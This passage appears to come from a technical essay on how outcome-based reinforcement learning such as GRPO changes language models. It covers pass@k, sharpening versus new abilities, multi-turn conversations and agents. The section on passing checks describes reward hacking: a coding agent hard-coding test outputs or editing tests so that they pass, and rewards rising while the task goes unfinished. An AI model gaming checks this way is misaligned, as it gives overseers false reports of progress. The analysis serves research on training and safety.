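Sampling from the power distribution closed 87% of the gap between the base model and GRPO on MATH500, and sampling at a low temperature alone closed two thirds of it. With many attempts per problem (high k), power sampling solved as many problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

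Much of GRPO's gain on these tests therefore seems to come from sharpening. The experiment is less informative about very hard problems, because the base model already solved half of MATH500 on the first attempt. GRPO was also easy to beat in some comparisons. It lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

### Evidence for new abilities

Pretraining corpora already contain a lot of mathematics and programming, which may leave outcome training little to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what the base model had learned by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*). They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky answers.

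On problems of the original lengths, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' results. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems longer than the original ones. The improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model's pass@128 was close to zero. This is the clearest evidence that outcome training can extend what a model solves, although it comes from very small models and artificial problems.

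The results for larger models are harder to interpret. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points. But in each of three rounds they first fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit, and Yue and colleagues would also expect a teacher to add something new.

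*KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, an agent based on GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with the best of two attempts than the base model did with the best of sixteen. The agent also solved some tasks that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. The base model may still have been able to solve those tasks, because a model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time will fail sixteen times in a row in 61% of cases.

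Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. When a second model also gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the rate rose to 92.2%, and some solutions combined steps differently from the researchers' own derivation. They see this as evidence against a fixed limit set by the base model. But the initial 3.9% was five correct solutions in 128 samples, so the model could already solve the problem as measured by pass@128. The partial credit also supplied information about how to solve it.

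### How rare is too rare?

How often training finds a success to reinforce explains some of the disagreement. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to learning. With eight attempts per group, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time does so in 0.8%.

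*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests models on physics questions in which a familiar formula no longer applies. Reinforcement learning brought a 9-billion-parameter model up to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the trained model rarely solved questions that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts. In one set of eight physical mechanisms, the model earned no reward on seven, with roughly 8,500 samples for each. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical result consistent with this. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from outcomes may need exponentially many checks to improve significantly on the base model.

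*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) presents a way to predict how many successes RL needs. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player has to use a hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching tools in time, then applied GRPO to the models.

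When such switches were rare, almost every run learned to switch for all nine rules in the test or for none of them. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. For G groups of N attempts, each succeeding in this way with probability p, the number is

G × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

A run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups. One switch was so rare that no run learned it with the usual amount of training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The threshold of 35 depended on the learning rate, the model's size and other settings, so it does not apply to large models.

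When a run failed, training cut the small initial probability of switching tools by between a quarter and a half. The key still worked most of the time, so training kept reinforcing it. This may help explain why pass@k can fall at high k. In one successful run, however, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to change tools after repeated failures.

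More training does not always help. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models by five methods, and accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to concentration on a single strategy for each problem. Training on several suggested strategies, and balancing how fast each one grew, produced scores up to 13.4 points higher than other methods.

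### What counts as new?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a base model has a 30% chance of choosing the right one at each point. It will complete the proof about six times in a million attempts. If training raises that chance to 90% at each step, the model will complete the proof about 35% of the time. This can be called sharpening, because the base model already chose each right step fairly often, or a new ability, because the base model would almost certainly not have completed the proof in a few hundred attempts.

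Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it can carry out the separate steps but almost never combines them, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't carry out the steps, it has to learn those first. Qu tested this scheme on artificial tasks with three small models, so it is better supported as a way to sort the conflicting results than as a prediction about large models.

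### When a reply changes the next message

A check on one response doesn't measure what happens afterwards. Clay and colleagues point out that this makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the model makes one choice per prompt, and that choice doesn't affect later prompts. In a conversation, however, the next input depends on how the user responds to the last reply.

The best single reply can therefore make a conversation worse. Suppose a user asks for an article, and the request could mean two things. If the assistant writes a draft immediately, it has a 60% chance of guessing the right meaning. If it guesses wrong, half of users give up, and the other half explain what they wanted and get it on the second try. Alternatively, the assistant can ask which meaning the user intended and then write the right draft. Let success be worth 1 and each message from the assistant cost 0.1. Drafting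 immediately is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.68

Asking first is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A rater who saw only the first reply might well prefer the draft, because the question contains no article.

In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained models to take later turns of a conversation into account. To score a reply, they had another model play the user for the next few turns and assessed where the conversation led. They used these scores to fine-tune the assistant. The resulting models performed on average 18.5% better than the comparison models on tasks that included writing documents, programming and mathematics. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

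The simulated user is a weak point because assistants tend to play that role badly. If the simulator answers every question patiently, training will reward asking more questions than real people want. The developers also still have to decide what makes a conversation good, which can bring back the problems of measuring approval.

For a conversation, π(y|x) becomes π(y|h), where h is the whole conversation so far. The reward for a reply becomes the average outcome of the conversations that could follow it. This average depends on the user and on the assistant's later replies, so a reply that is good for one assistant can be bad for another that handles the next turn poorly.

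### Agents and their inputs

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a fixed set of prompts that the model's responses could not change. An agent's actions change the files, web pages and error messages it reads next, so each update to the agent also changes the inputs it trains on.

This is a particular problem for SFT on demonstrations by skilled people or models, which contain few examples of what to do after a bad mistake. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong while its situation resembles the demonstrations, but gets every step wrong after its first error. On average, it will get about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, or about 70 times as many. If it always recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

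Reinforcement learning can help because the agent trains on the situations that its own actions create. In the games with keys and chests, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could compare each choice with the best possible one. For a lock that had changed in 5% of games, the best policy was to try the key twice and then use the hammer. When the training games showed switching often enough, the base model chose the hammer with 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two, nearly matching the players in its corpus. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities were 10% and 77%, closer to the best policy.

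The trained model was further from the corpus and made better decisions. Across these experiments, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best policy. The goal was to act well on the evidence from earlier actions, not to match a distribution of human or demonstrated choices.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An automatic check measures only part of what its designers want, and an agent often has several ways to satisfy it. Suppose developers ask a coding agent to fix a bug and reward it if all the tests pass. It could repair the program, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or change the tests. All three earn the same reward, but the agent can change the tests only because it can edit the test files.

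Outcome training can reinforce such shortcuts most strongly on hard tasks. Suppose the starting model takes a shortcut 1% of the time on every bug, and repairs an easy bug 40% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time. If we keep only the attempts that pass, as the ideal target does, shortcuts make up 2% of them for the easy bug and 91% for the hard one. Training on the hard bug therefore mostly reinforces cheating, and the habit may spread to tasks that the agent could have done honestly.

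Clay and colleagues documented a mild case in 2026, in a simpler setting than an agent's. They trained a model never to give the right answer to their AIME problem, then trained it with partial credit for intermediate steps. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. The model wasn't cheating, because it earned the credit for real progress. But a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement and missed that the model never completed the task.

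More detailed checks can still help. Clay and colleagues, in their experiment with a line of film dialogue, added a penalty for length so that a model could not succeed by rambling until the line appeared. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in its reward. The problems they used came with a complete record of the correct steps, which developers do not have for most work.

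### A distribution over action sequences

A defender of the distribution account can reply that it needs only a larger unit. Let τ be a trajectory, which includes the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions. Its probability is

p_π(τ) = Π π(a_t | h_t) × E(o_t | h_t, a_t)

Here h_t is the history before step t, a_t is the agent's action, and E(o_t | h_t, a_t) is the probability that the environment responds with o_t. If R(τ) is the reward for the whole trajectory and p₀(τ) its probability under the reference model, the derivation of the tilted distribution works as before:

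p*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

This also covers conversations, with the user as the environment. It handles delayed consequences correctly because the reward applies to the whole trajectory. It also includes the changing inputs, since each history is part of the trajectory.

But the agent controls only some of the terms in the product, so it may not be able to reach this target. Suppose an agent can make a careful repair that always earns 1, or a risky one that earns 5 with a probability of 10% and otherwise earns nothing. The reference model chooses each repair half the time. At β = 1, the risky repair makes up 85% of the tilted distribution and succeeds in 94% of those trajectories. No agent can produce this distribution, because the risky repair's chance of success stays at 10% whatever the agent does. The policy that maximises the penalised reward weights each action by its average reward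 and chooses the risky repair only 38% of the time.

The larger unit also doesn't make R(τ) a good measure. If changing the tests earns as much reward as repairing the program, p* will include trajectories in which the agent changes the tests. And p* is specific to the training environment. When a button on a website moves or a software library's commands change, the same policy produces different trajectories, and the old target does not determine what the agent should do next.
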